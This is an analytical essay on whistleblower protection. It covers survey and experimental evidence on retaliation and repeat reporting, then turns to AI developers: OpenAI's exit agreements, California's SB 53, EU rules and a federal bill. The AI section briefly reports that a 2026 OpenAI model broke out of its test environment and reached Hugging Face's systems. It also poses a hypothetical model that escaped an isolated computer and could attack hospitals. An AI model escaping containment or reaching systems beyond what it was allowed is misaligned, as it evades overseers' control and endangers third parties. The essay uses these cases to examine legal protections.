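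Finally, people may value a fair process whatever the result. In GAO's survey, people whose complaints the office closed after an investigation got no more corrective action than people whose complaints it closed at first screening. Yet 68% of those whose complaints were investigated rated the office low, compared with 85% of those screened out, and they were much more likely to have received the information they needed. This suggests that being heard and kept informed improves ratings even when people lose. But the complaints that reached investigators were probably stronger, and the people who made them may have viewed the office differently to begin with.

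VoiceGuard found, less encouragingly, that keeping people informed did little to reduce their disillusionment if their report changed nothing. This finding comes from a handful of people, so it hardly outweighs GAO's, but it fits the view that futility discourages whistleblowers more than anything else.

If a fair process makes whistleblowers more willing to report again, an agency could increase that willingness by explaining its decisions and answering letters, without winning any more cases. But if only the result matters, these steps would improve the agency's ratings without changing whistleblowers' willingness to report again.

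### A study that could separate these effects

A better study would start when people file a complaint, before anyone knows the result. Researchers would ask how badly the employer had harmed them so far, how likely they thought they were to win, and whether they would report again. They would repeat the last question after the decision and again a few years later, and ask people to rate the process and the result separately. The Office of Special Counsel surveys people only after it has closed their cases. In its *Supporting Statement B (OSC Survey Renewal)*, it says it is developing a test survey for people with open cases and expects them to report higher satisfaction, so the timing of a survey alone could change the answers considerably.

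To isolate the effect of the process, the agency could send a random half of complainants monthly updates from a named caseworker. The updates would not affect the merits of a case, so if the people who received them were more willing to report again than the rest, the process would be the likely reason. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share willing to report again would take about 290 people in each group, at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of finding a real effect. GAO received enough replies in 1993 for a study of that size.

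An agency could assign cases to examiners at random, though it could not fairly decide them that way. Some examiners would send more complaints to investigators than others, so researchers could compare people assigned to lenient and strict examiners. Strict examiners might also be less helpful, which is another reason to ask about the process separately. This comparison would need thousands of cases, because only about one in 13 of GAO's respondents had won corrective action, and the choice of examiner would change the result in only some cases.

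The study would also need whistleblowers who never sought protection, including those whose employers did not retaliate against them. Researchers could find them through general employee surveys, as they did in the Australian public service.

The Office of Special Counsel is also well placed to observe behaviour, because it receives both reports of wrongdoing and complaints about retaliation. It could count how many former complainants later report a different wrong to it, and compare those who had been satisfied with those who had not. GAO's survey could not have shown this, because it left out everyone who had filed more than one complaint, including the people who had gone back to the office to report again. GAO excluded them because they might confuse their cases, which was reasonable for a survey rating the office.

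A much cheaper first step would be to add a question to the office's annual survey asking whether people would report wrongdoing again. The answers would show whether satisfied users are more willing than dissatisfied ones, though not what caused any difference.

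## Do protection laws lead more people to report, or fewer employers to retaliate?

Laws that forbid retaliation have had little visible effect on how many people report wrongdoing or how many suffer retaliation. But people do report more when losing their job would harm them less, and in experiments they report more when their employer cannot dismiss them. Protection can probably encourage reporting, but a ban that few whistleblowers manage to enforce may not protect them much. None of this research tested whether a law makes people who have suffered retaliation more likely to report again.

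### American federal employees

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 was the first US law to protect federal employees in general when they report wrongdoing. Congress expected it to lead more of them to come forward. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) compares surveys of federal employees from 1980 and 1983. The table covers the 14 agencies included in both surveys.

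| | 1980 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year | 45% | 25% |
| Of those, people who reported it | 30% | 31% |
| Of people who reported, those whose identity stayed hidden | 24% | 41% |
| Of people whose identity was known, those who suffered reprisal or threats of it | 20% | 23% |
| Of people who kept quiet, those who thought nothing would be done | 53% | 53% |
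| Of people who kept quiet, those who feared reprisal | 20% | 37% |

The Board concluded that there was no measurable progress in employees' willingness to report or in the protection of those who did. But the Act was already in force before the first survey, so the comparison shows only whether the law became more effective as it became established, not how employees would have behaved without it.

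The 1983 sample was also too small to detect modest improvements. About 560 people in the 14 agencies had seen wrongdoing, and only about 100 of them had reported it and been identified. Given sampling error, the share who reported could have risen by up to about five percentage points. The true reprisal rate in 1983 could have been from about 15% to 31%, so it may have fallen.

Anonymity seems to have protected people better than the ban did. Assuming nobody whose identity stayed hidden suffered reprisal, the share of all reporters who suffered or were threatened with it fell slightly, from about 15% to 14%, even though the risk for identified reporters rose. Employees may have learned to protect themselves because they didn't trust the law.

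A count of reports is a poor test of a protection law, because a law that deters wrongdoing can reduce the number of reports while making each witness more willing to come forward. The Board avoided this problem by asking employees whether they had seen wrongdoing. The share of all employees who reported something fell from about 13.5% to 8%, almost entirely because fewer had seen anything to report. The Board couldn't say why the number of witnesses fell so much.

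Employees with more than 30 years of service reported wrongdoing at a rate of 42%, compared with at most 31% for any group with less service. The Board suggested that many of them could retire and so had less to fear. That explanation is plausible, but if it were right, employees aged 60 or over should have reported most often, and they reported less often than those in their fifties. Long-serving employees are also more likely to be managers, who have a duty to deal with such problems.

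The surveys covered any report in the previous year, so they combine people reporting for the first time with people who had reported before.

### Evidence from other laws

In *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process*, Near, Dworkin and Miceli (1993) concluded that legal sanctions had been "singularly unsuccessful in encouraging whistle-blowing". They reviewed research on federal employees before and after a legal change, and a comparison of American states with and without whistleblower laws. They also looked at people whose jobs included reporting wrongdoing, and who were backed by their organisation's own procedures but had no legal protection. These procedures seemed to work somewhat better than laws, both for the whistleblowers and for their organisations.

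The comparison of laws with procedures is fairly weak, because someone whose job is to report problems differs from an ordinary employee in more than the rules that protect them. Managers expect an auditor to find fault and may not see her report as disloyal. Organisations that set up good procedures are probably also more willing to hear bad news. Comparing states has a similar problem, since a state may pass a whistleblower law because it has had unusually bad cases of retaliation.

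For *Anti-Corruption Policy and Whistle-Blowing Intentions* (2023), Lee, Walter and Park surveyed more than 5,000 South Korean civil servants, some before the Improper Solicitation and Graft Act of 2016 took effect and others afterwards. They matched the two groups on personal characteristics to make them comparable. Once the act was in force, men, older employees and senior officials were more willing to report than women, younger employees and junior officials. Lee and colleagues suggest that the more willing groups' greater power and prestige may explain this.

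If a law mainly encourages people who already have power, it may do little for someone who has suffered for an earlier report, because retaliation often takes away rank, allies and reputation. The inspector starting again at the bakery would be in a weaker position than she was at the meat plant, even though the same law covers her. This is an extrapolation, because Lee and colleagues measured stated intentions and did not study people who had suffered retaliation. The act also changed what counted as wrongdoing, so protection may not have caused the differences they found.

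Most research on what would encourage people to report relies on hypothetical cases or people's general views. This is a weakness because people facing a hypothetical case tend to underestimate how much retaliation would affect them. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of whistleblowing intentions and listed legal protection among the relevant factors, but only 30 of those studies dealt with past events.

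### When losing a job costs less

Some of the best evidence that protection can matter comes from large increases in unemployment benefits in the United States, which Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*. Higher benefits reduce the income an employee loses if dismissed, but they don't make retaliation illegal or signal that the government approves of reporting. In the simple model used earlier, where someone reports if *p* × *B* > *q* × *C*, higher benefits lower only *C*, the cost of retaliation.

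Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator when unemployment benefits rose. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. The increase in complaints was concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, as we would expect if fear of losing their jobs had been keeping people quiet.

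This evidence is more valuable than another survey of intentions because it is about behaviour. But the complaints are counted by workplace, so we can't tell whether they came from people who had complained before. Higher benefits would also help only some of those people. They would make a second report less frightening for someone who has found another job, but they can't restore a damaged reputation. They are also temporary, and whistleblowers can be out of work for years.

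Rewards also affect whether people report. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied court decisions that raised the financial incentives to sue under the US False Claims Act. People then filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them, so the extra cases were probably not just weak ones. Unlike compensation, a reward depends on proving the fraud rather than the retaliation, so someone who lost her job over a first report might still find it attractive, even if she had little faith in the courts to protect her.

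### Protection in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can observe wrongdoing that nobody reports, which is nearly impossible in a real workplace. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) reports an experiment in which 600 people, nearly all students in Hamburg, played a game for money. Each group had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule, and the bystander would lose up to 70. The employee decided whether to report it, the prosecutor whether to investigate, and the employer then decided whether to dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage of 40 points.

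Some employees were more productive than the replacement the employer could hire, and some were less. In one version of the game employees had no protection, and in another the employer could not dismiss anyone who had filed a report, whether or not the report was true.

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
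| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported misconduct that had not happened | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who reported misconduct that had not happened | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Employers of less productive employees who broke the rule | 38% | 39% |
| Employers of more productive employees who broke the rule | 42% | 56% |

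Protection raised the reporting of real misconduct by more than 20 percentage points among both more and less productive employees. But false reports rose by about as much among the more productive employees, and by 58 points among the less productive ones. Prosecutors couldn't tell true reports from false ones, and they investigated fewer of them. The chance that an investigation would uncover real misconduct fell from about 71% to 62%, based on the combined reporting and investigation rates, averaged across the two types of employee. Employers broke the rule at least as often as before, and the apparent increase among employers of more productive employees was not statistically significant.

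The game probably exaggerates the problem of false reports, because less productive employees faced almost certain dismissal if they didn't report and lost nothing by reporting falsely. A real employee who invents an accusation risks her reputation and her relationships with colleagues, even if the law protects her job. False reports were much rarer in a third version of the game, which protected employees only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. But a real law with that rule would leave honest people unprotected whenever the authorities failed to investigate. In a 2020 revision of the paper, Mechtenberg and colleagues found that false reports could not fully explain why prosecutors became less responsive.

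The experiment also shows that some people will retaliate even at a loss to themselves. Without protection, employers dismissed 30% of the more productive employees who had reported, compared with 1% of those who hadn't. The employer lost ten points with each of these dismissals, because the replacement was less productive. However, the experiment can't show whether a law would reduce such retaliation, because under protection the computer made dismissal impossible, and no real law prevents it so reliably.

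In *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, Wallmeier and Promann (2025) ran a similar experiment in which every report led to an investigation. A manager could embezzle money, an employee could report it, and the manager then decided how far to trust the employee with more money. Protection again increased both honest and false reports, but it also reduced embezzlement. The investigations may well explain the difference from the Hamburg students' first game. If so, protecting whistleblowers deters wrongdoing only when the authorities still act on their reports.

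Managers and employees also cooperated less when employees had both anonymity and protection from financial loss. A law that stops a manager from dismissing a whistleblower can't make the manager trust her. If she stays with the same employer, that loss of trust could matter a good deal when she next sees something wrong.

#### A hint about repeat reports

The first experiment comes close to studying repeat reporting, though neither was designed to. Students played 30 rounds and met a new group each time, so someone whose employer dismissed her for reporting in one round could later play as an employee again, with a new employer and a new wrong to report. This is the inspector's situation at the bakery, except that the stakes in the experiment were tiny.

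Mechtenberg and colleagues averaged each person's decisions over the rounds, so they did not compare students who had suffered retaliation with those who had not. But they found that without protection, behaviour was about the same in the first, middle and last ten rounds, although by the end many more students must have lost a wage after reporting. If that experience had strongly discouraged them, reporting should have fallen.

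This is only weak evidence that retaliation doesn't discourage new reports. Losing 40 points cost a student less than three euros, and only if the computer later chose that round for payment. Some students may also have become less willing to report while others became more willing. Researchers could run a better test with existing data by comparing how often each student reported real misconduct before and after an employer first dismissed them for it, with students who reported but weren't dismissed as a comparison group.

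### How a law could affect a second report

A protection law could encourage a second report by deterring employers from retaliating, or by providing quick help that reduces the harm when they do. It could also show that the authorities want to hear about wrongdoing, which might persuade people that reporting is not futile. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) reports that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programmes and unsure whether regulators will investigate. A well-publicised law could help with both problems.

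People who have reported before already know that the law exists, and many have seen how it works in practice. If it failed them, a new announcement that the government protects whistleblowers will probably convince them less than it convinces colleagues who have never relied on the law.

Retaliation claims under these laws often fail. *Are whistleblowing laws working?* (2021), by Feinstein, Devine and colleagues, examined retaliation cases in 37 countries with national whistleblower laws. In countries with at least 30 cases, slightly less than 13% of whistleblowers won a formal final decision. Those who won usually received little compensation, and in many countries hardly anyone used the law. The study was a joint project of the International Bar Association and the Government Accountability Project, which campaigns for stronger laws, but other sources also show that many whistleblowers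 get no remedy. According to Mechtenberg and colleagues, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles retaliation complaints under many federal laws, dismissed 56% of the 27,921 cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. In GAO's survey of federal employees, only about one respondent in 13 had obtained corrective action.

These rates don't measure the odds for someone with a strong case. Employers have good reason to settle cases they expect to lose, and settlements are usually missing from public records, so the cases that reach a final decision may be weaker than average. Some complaints also fail because the person missed a deadline or reported something the law doesn't cover, and a whistleblower might avoid those mistakes the second time.

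One case could change what someone expects from the law. Suppose, as an invented example, that the inspector initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the system is good, meaning that people with claims like hers win 80% of the time. Otherwise, they win only 13% of the time. She would then put her own chance of winning at 53%.

| Invented example | Chance that the system is good | Expected chance of winning next time |
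|---|---|---|
| Before her case | 60% | 53% |
| After she wins | 90% | 73% |
| After she loses | 26% | 30% |

One defeat cuts her expected chance of winning a second case by almost half. A law could therefore encourage many first reports because people overestimate its protection, but have much less influence on people who have already tried to use it. Researchers who measure only first reports would then overestimate how much the law helps someone who has already suffered retaliation.

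### Compensation or prevention?

Park and Lewis believe that criminal penalties and easy access to injunctions would achieve more than compensation alone. Their survey can't show whether they are right, but success rates are another way to assess the argument.

Compensation does little to reduce the expected cost of reporting if few people receive it. Kenny and colleagues' respondents had lost an average of about £217,000. If 13% of such people recovered everything and the rest recovered nothing, the average payment would be about £28,000, leaving an average loss of £189,000. Raising awards by half would add only about £14,000 to the average payment. Courts would have to compensate half of all whistleblowers in full to halve the expected loss. This estimate leaves out settlements, which would reduce the average loss, and legal limits on awards, which would increase it.

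Delay reduces the value of compensation further, because a whistleblower without wages may be financially ruined before she wins her case. So Park and Lewis are probably right that early help is worth more than the same amount of money later.

But injunctions would not necessarily help more people. If courts keep a whistleblower in her job only when they are confident she will win, injunctions will help roughly the same small group as compensation does, though much sooner. The word "easy" in Park and Lewis's proposal therefore matters. Injunctions would protect many more people if whistleblowers needed only to show a plausible link between their report and the dismissal, though someone facing dismissal for other reasons could then more easily keep her job by filing a weak report. An injunction also matters less to someone whose colleagues have made her workplace unbearable.

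The case for criminal penalties is more doubtful. A manager who expects no one to prove retaliation has little reason to fear even a long prison sentence. Prosecutors must usually meet a higher standard of proof than a whistleblower who sues her employer, so convictions are likely to be rare. The American law of 1978 allowed sanctions against officials who retaliated, but the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board found no sign that reprisals became less common over the next few years. Those sanctions may have been too mild or too rarely used, so this is only slight evidence against criminal penalties.

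The research on unemployment benefits suggests that money can encourage reporting when people can count on receiving it soon after they lose their job. The problem with compensation may therefore be mainly that it arrives late and few people get it. A government could pay whistleblowers part of their lost wages while their cases are pending, and not ask for the money back if they reported in good faith but lost. This would cost more and attract some weak claims, but it would help people who need to pay the rent long before a court rules.

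South Korea could provide a useful test of whether early help makes people more likely to report again, because its Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission can already pay relief money for lost wages and legal costs. Researchers could compare people who received this money quickly with similar people who waited longer because of backlogs, and count how many in each group later reported different wrongdoing. Few whistleblowers ask the Commission for protection, so the study might need many years of cases.

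## What binds and what protects AI developers who want to report?

At the end of 2026, American law protects AI developers fairly well when they tell the government that their employer has broken the law. It protects them much less when they warn of dangers that don't involve breaking the law, which include many of the dangers that worry them. California protects some of these warnings, but only when they come from safety staff and concern possible catastrophes. A federal bill that would cover far more has not passed. Contracts can also be an obstacle, and the best-known example comes from OpenAI.

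### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement to sign that contained nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms (quoted in Willison, 2024). It forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

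Employers often offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, and someone who refuses loses only the extra money. OpenAI's terms were harsher because they put at risk what people had already earned, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) writes in *OpenAI: Fallout* that the company also gave people little time to sign and threatened to stop them selling their equity. When a company's shares don't trade publicly, that threat is nearly as serious as confiscation, because people can sell only when the company lets them.

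Mowshowitz also writes that everyone signed until researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused. If so, the secrecy clause explains how the agreement stayed hidden for years, since everyone who left under it had promised not to mention it.

Kokotajlo left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put his vested equity at nearly $2 million. According to *OpenAI: Exodus*, an earlier post in Mowshowitz's series, the equity made up 85% of his family's net worth. These figures imply that the family had about $350,000 besides the equity. Because he refused to sign, he was free to criticise OpenAI, but he was still under a nondisclosure agreement and could not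 reveal its confidential information.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He also said that the clause should never have existed and that he had not known about it, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Documents that surfaced later gave the company broad power over employees' equity. Altman had signed them, though he may not have read them closely. The lack of confiscations is little evidence that the clause was harmless, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if everyone obeys it.

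OpenAI then backed down and told former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity. The company also released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it, but not from their duty to keep its information confidential.

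### The open letter and the complaint

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them because those laws cover illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

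The signatories asked companies to give up nondisparagement agreements about risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to let staff report anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. This last request is the most contentious, because it asks employers to accept some breaches of their nondisclosure agreements. A company could reasonably object that the employee would decide when the other channels had failed, and that details of a dangerous capability might help someone misuse it. But without such an exception, a company that ignores every internal warning can also keep those warnings from the public.

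In July 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. In a letter to its chair, they asked the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from contacting regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*, an article on a job-listings site, reports that the whistleblowers alleged OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that the government pays some whistleblowers.

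If these allegations are true, the agreements went well beyond protecting OpenAI's reputation. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long worked on whistleblower laws, wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling legally protected reports to regulators (Grassley, 2024).

### What a nondisclosure agreement cannot block

Several US laws override private contracts. The complaint relied on one of them, the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC's staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. An AI developer could rely on it if, for example, her company had told investors that a model passed a safety test that it had failed, but not merely because the model was dangerous.

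The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity from trade-secret claims to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. In AI, trade secrets might include a model's design or its test results. The immunity also covers documents filed in court under seal. It does not cover giving the secret to a journalist, and it does not stop an employer from dismissing the person who reported.

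Other laws forbid dismissal, but each covers only certain people or subjects. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies with AI products if their report concerns securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. California's general whistleblower law is more useful to most AI developers. It protects any employee who tells a government agency, or a manager able to deal with the problem, about a suspected violation of state or federal law. It also bars employers from adopting rules that prevent such reports.

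All of these laws require a suspected violation, and someone who warns early may not be able to point to one. Sayidali and colleagues give an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body. Breaking into another company's computers is usually a crime, but no break-in would have happened yet when she gave her warning. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected her.

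Federal law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken, but it gives private-sector employees no general protection of this kind.

### What companies have promised

Where the law doesn't help, developers depend on their employer's policies. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Anthropic, in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, promised not to impose nondisparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. It also promised that people could disclose the existence of any such term, which would prevent the terms from being kept secret, as OpenAI's agreements were. These promises are valuable, but a company can rewrite its policies, and employees may have trouble enforcing them.

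Meta has enforced a nondisparagement agreement against a former employee. In March 2025, it obtained an emergency order from a private arbitrator that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company. She testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month. Wynn-Williams was not an AI developer, but the same kind of clause could bind one, and her case shows that it can stop someone from promoting a book without preventing them from testifying to Congress.

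British law protects workers, including staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. It also voids any contract term that forbids such a report.

Since 2026, California law has set a minimum standard for AI companies' internal reporting channels. It very probably applies to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI.

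### California's SB 53

That law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

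Few of the developers' employees can use the whistleblower protections in California's frontier AI law. The law protects a "covered employee", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risks of critical safety incidents. This would include most safety testers and probably some security staff, but leave out many of the engineers who build the models and the products based on them. The boundary will remain uncertain until courts rule on it. For example, someone who spends one day a week fixing security flaws might count as addressing the risks.

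A covered employee may report two kinds of problem. One is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

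- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

A covered employee may also report a violation of SB 53 itself, without showing that more than 50 people are in danger. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this when they write that the act protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If a company commits in its framework to testing a model before release and skips the test, a covered employee can report the omission even if she thinks the model is harmless. Developers also violate the act if they make materially false statements about catastrophic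 risk or fail to report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

The second route is limited because most of these duties also concern catastrophic risk. A company can also write a framework that promises very little, which would leave employees few violations to report.

Employees can report to California's Attorney General, to federal authorities or inside the company, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The list does not include journalists or California's Office of Emergency Services, although the act requires that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public. An employee who used the office's public form might therefore lose the protection she would have had by writing to the Attorney General, unless another law covered her.

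Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may never learn what they contain. The Attorney General may share them with legislators, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first consider any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. These limits should reassure someone who wants to report a danger without publishing instructions for causing it.

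Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that they must give the person who reported monthly updates and send quarterly summaries to the company's officers and directors. Regular updates could help counter the belief that nothing will be done, the most common reason for staying silent in the Australian survey. But anonymity will be hard to protect if only three people ran the test being reported.

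The act forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, and it forbids retaliation for making one. According to the legislature's summary on CalMatters, an employee who wins her case can recover her lawyers' fees. She can also ask a court for an injunction while the case is pending, a form of early help that many other whistleblower laws lack. Once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

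This rule could matter a lot, because employers usually give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 might not have helped her, because concerns about child safety would rarely involve a catastrophe as the act defines it.

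In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticizes the act overall but welcomes its secure reporting channel and its requirement that companies tell staff about their rights.

### A tester and an engineer

Suppose a large AI company in San Francisco is about to release a model that broke out of an isolated computer during a test. A safety tester, whose job is to assess such risks, saw the breakout in her results, and a product engineer saw it in the logs while building a coding tool. Both believe the model could attack hospital computers and seriously injure more than 50 people, and both have told their managers, who plan to release it anyway. The tester and the engineer have signed the same nondisclosure agreement.

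The tester can write to the Attorney General. She is a covered employee, and an attack by a model that has escaped its developer's control fits the definition of a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable grounds for her belief but doesn't have to prove the attack will happen. The company can't use the nondisclosure agreement to stop her.

The engineer's legal position depends on whether the company is breaking the law. If its published framework says it will not release a model that has failed a containment test, the release would violate SB 53. He could then report the violation under California's general whistleblower law, which covers all employees, and the 2016 trade-secrets law would protect him if he had to reveal secrets to the Attorney General in confidence. If the framework leaves the decision to managers, he may have no violation to report. The company could then dismiss him and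 perhaps sue him for breaking the nondisclosure agreement. A court might well refuse to enforce the agreement against a warning about public safety, but he would find that out only after the company had sued.

| What they report, and to whom | Tester | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| A violation of SB 53, to the Attorney General | SB 53 protects her | California's general law protects him |
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no law, to the Attorney General | SB 53 protects her | No clear protection |
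| A serious but smaller danger that breaks no law, to the Attorney General | No clear protection | No clear protection |
| Confidential test results, to a journalist | No clear protection | No clear protection |

The engineer can work around the problem by taking his evidence to the tester, who could then report what they both know. Nondisclosure agreements don't usually forbid colleagues to discuss their work. But this works only if he can find a covered employee who agrees with him, and she would bear the risk of retaliation for both of them.

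If they later left the company and signed a nondisparagement agreement, they could not safely criticise the release in public, even using facts already in the newspapers. The tester would also be less certain of her right to report, because SB 53's definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former employees. An independent evaluator who tested the same model for the company would have the weakest claim, because she was never its employee.

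### Other states and the European Union

New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier AI, but their general employment laws may matter more to someone who wants to report. According to Sayidali and colleagues, states mostly protect only reports of legal violations, and New York is the exception. Its labour law covers any employee who reasonably believes that the employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois has had a similar rule since January 2025. In the company's New York office, the engineer would probably have the protection he lacks in San Francisco, and he would not need to predict a catastrophe.

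The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds breaches of that act. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through their work. They may go directly to a regulator. They may also go public if they have reported and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. This is close to what the Right to Warn signatories asked for.

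Contracts can't take away these rights. Someone who reasonably believes a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a nondisclosure agreement. If the employer then treats her badly, a court must presume the report was the reason unless the employer shows otherwise.

The directive does not cover dangers that break no law, but the AI Act narrows this gap. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health and safety. A company that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law, which would give its employees a breach to report. Legal duties like this one reduce employees' need for a separate right to report dangers.

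These European rules will help developers in the EU more than those in the United States. A developer in California may be able to send information to the EU's AI Office, but she is unlikely to get her job back from an American employer under European law.

### The federal bill

Grassley and five other U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May. It would protect both the tester and the engineer, because it covers all current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report any violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system.

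| | SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Federal bill (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Anyone who learns of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Dangers that break no law | Only catastrophic ones | No | Substantial and specific ones, if the company has not responded appropriately |
| Official recipients | Attorney General, federal authorities | Regulators | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
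| Public disclosure | No | As a last resort or in an emergency | No |

Whistleblowers would complain to the Department of Labor first. If the department had not decided within 180 days, they could go to federal court and ask for a jury. Those who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force people into arbitration before they sought a remedy.

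The Institute for Law & AI views the bill favourably, mainly because it covers dangers even when no law is broken. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have never read "substantial and specific danger" as requiring a catastrophe. The standard comes from the law on federal employees, so judges have decades of cases to draw on.

However, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill adds a condition the older law lacks. The company must have failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but fear that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. If the tester's managers had held one meeting about the escape before approving the release, they might claim to have responded appropriately. The problem may be less serious than Gitau and colleagues suggest, because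 the bill protects people who reasonably believe that a failure has occurred, even if they are wrong. But the tester would still need to know something about how her managers had responded, and a junior employee often won't.

Gitau and colleagues also note that the bill leaves out many independent evaluators, who often test a company's models under a partnership rather than a paid contract. The bill also does not cover violations of state law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have federal protection only if the breach also involved a danger or violated federal law. Employers could still threaten a foreign employee's visa.

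Equity is another weak point. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year in salary and $500,000 a year in equity as it vests. Her company dismisses her for reporting, and she wins her case a year later.

| Invented example | Lost in one year | Double back pay |
|---|---|---|
| If back pay includes equity | $900,000 | $1,800,000 |
| If back pay covers salary only | $900,000 | $800,000 |

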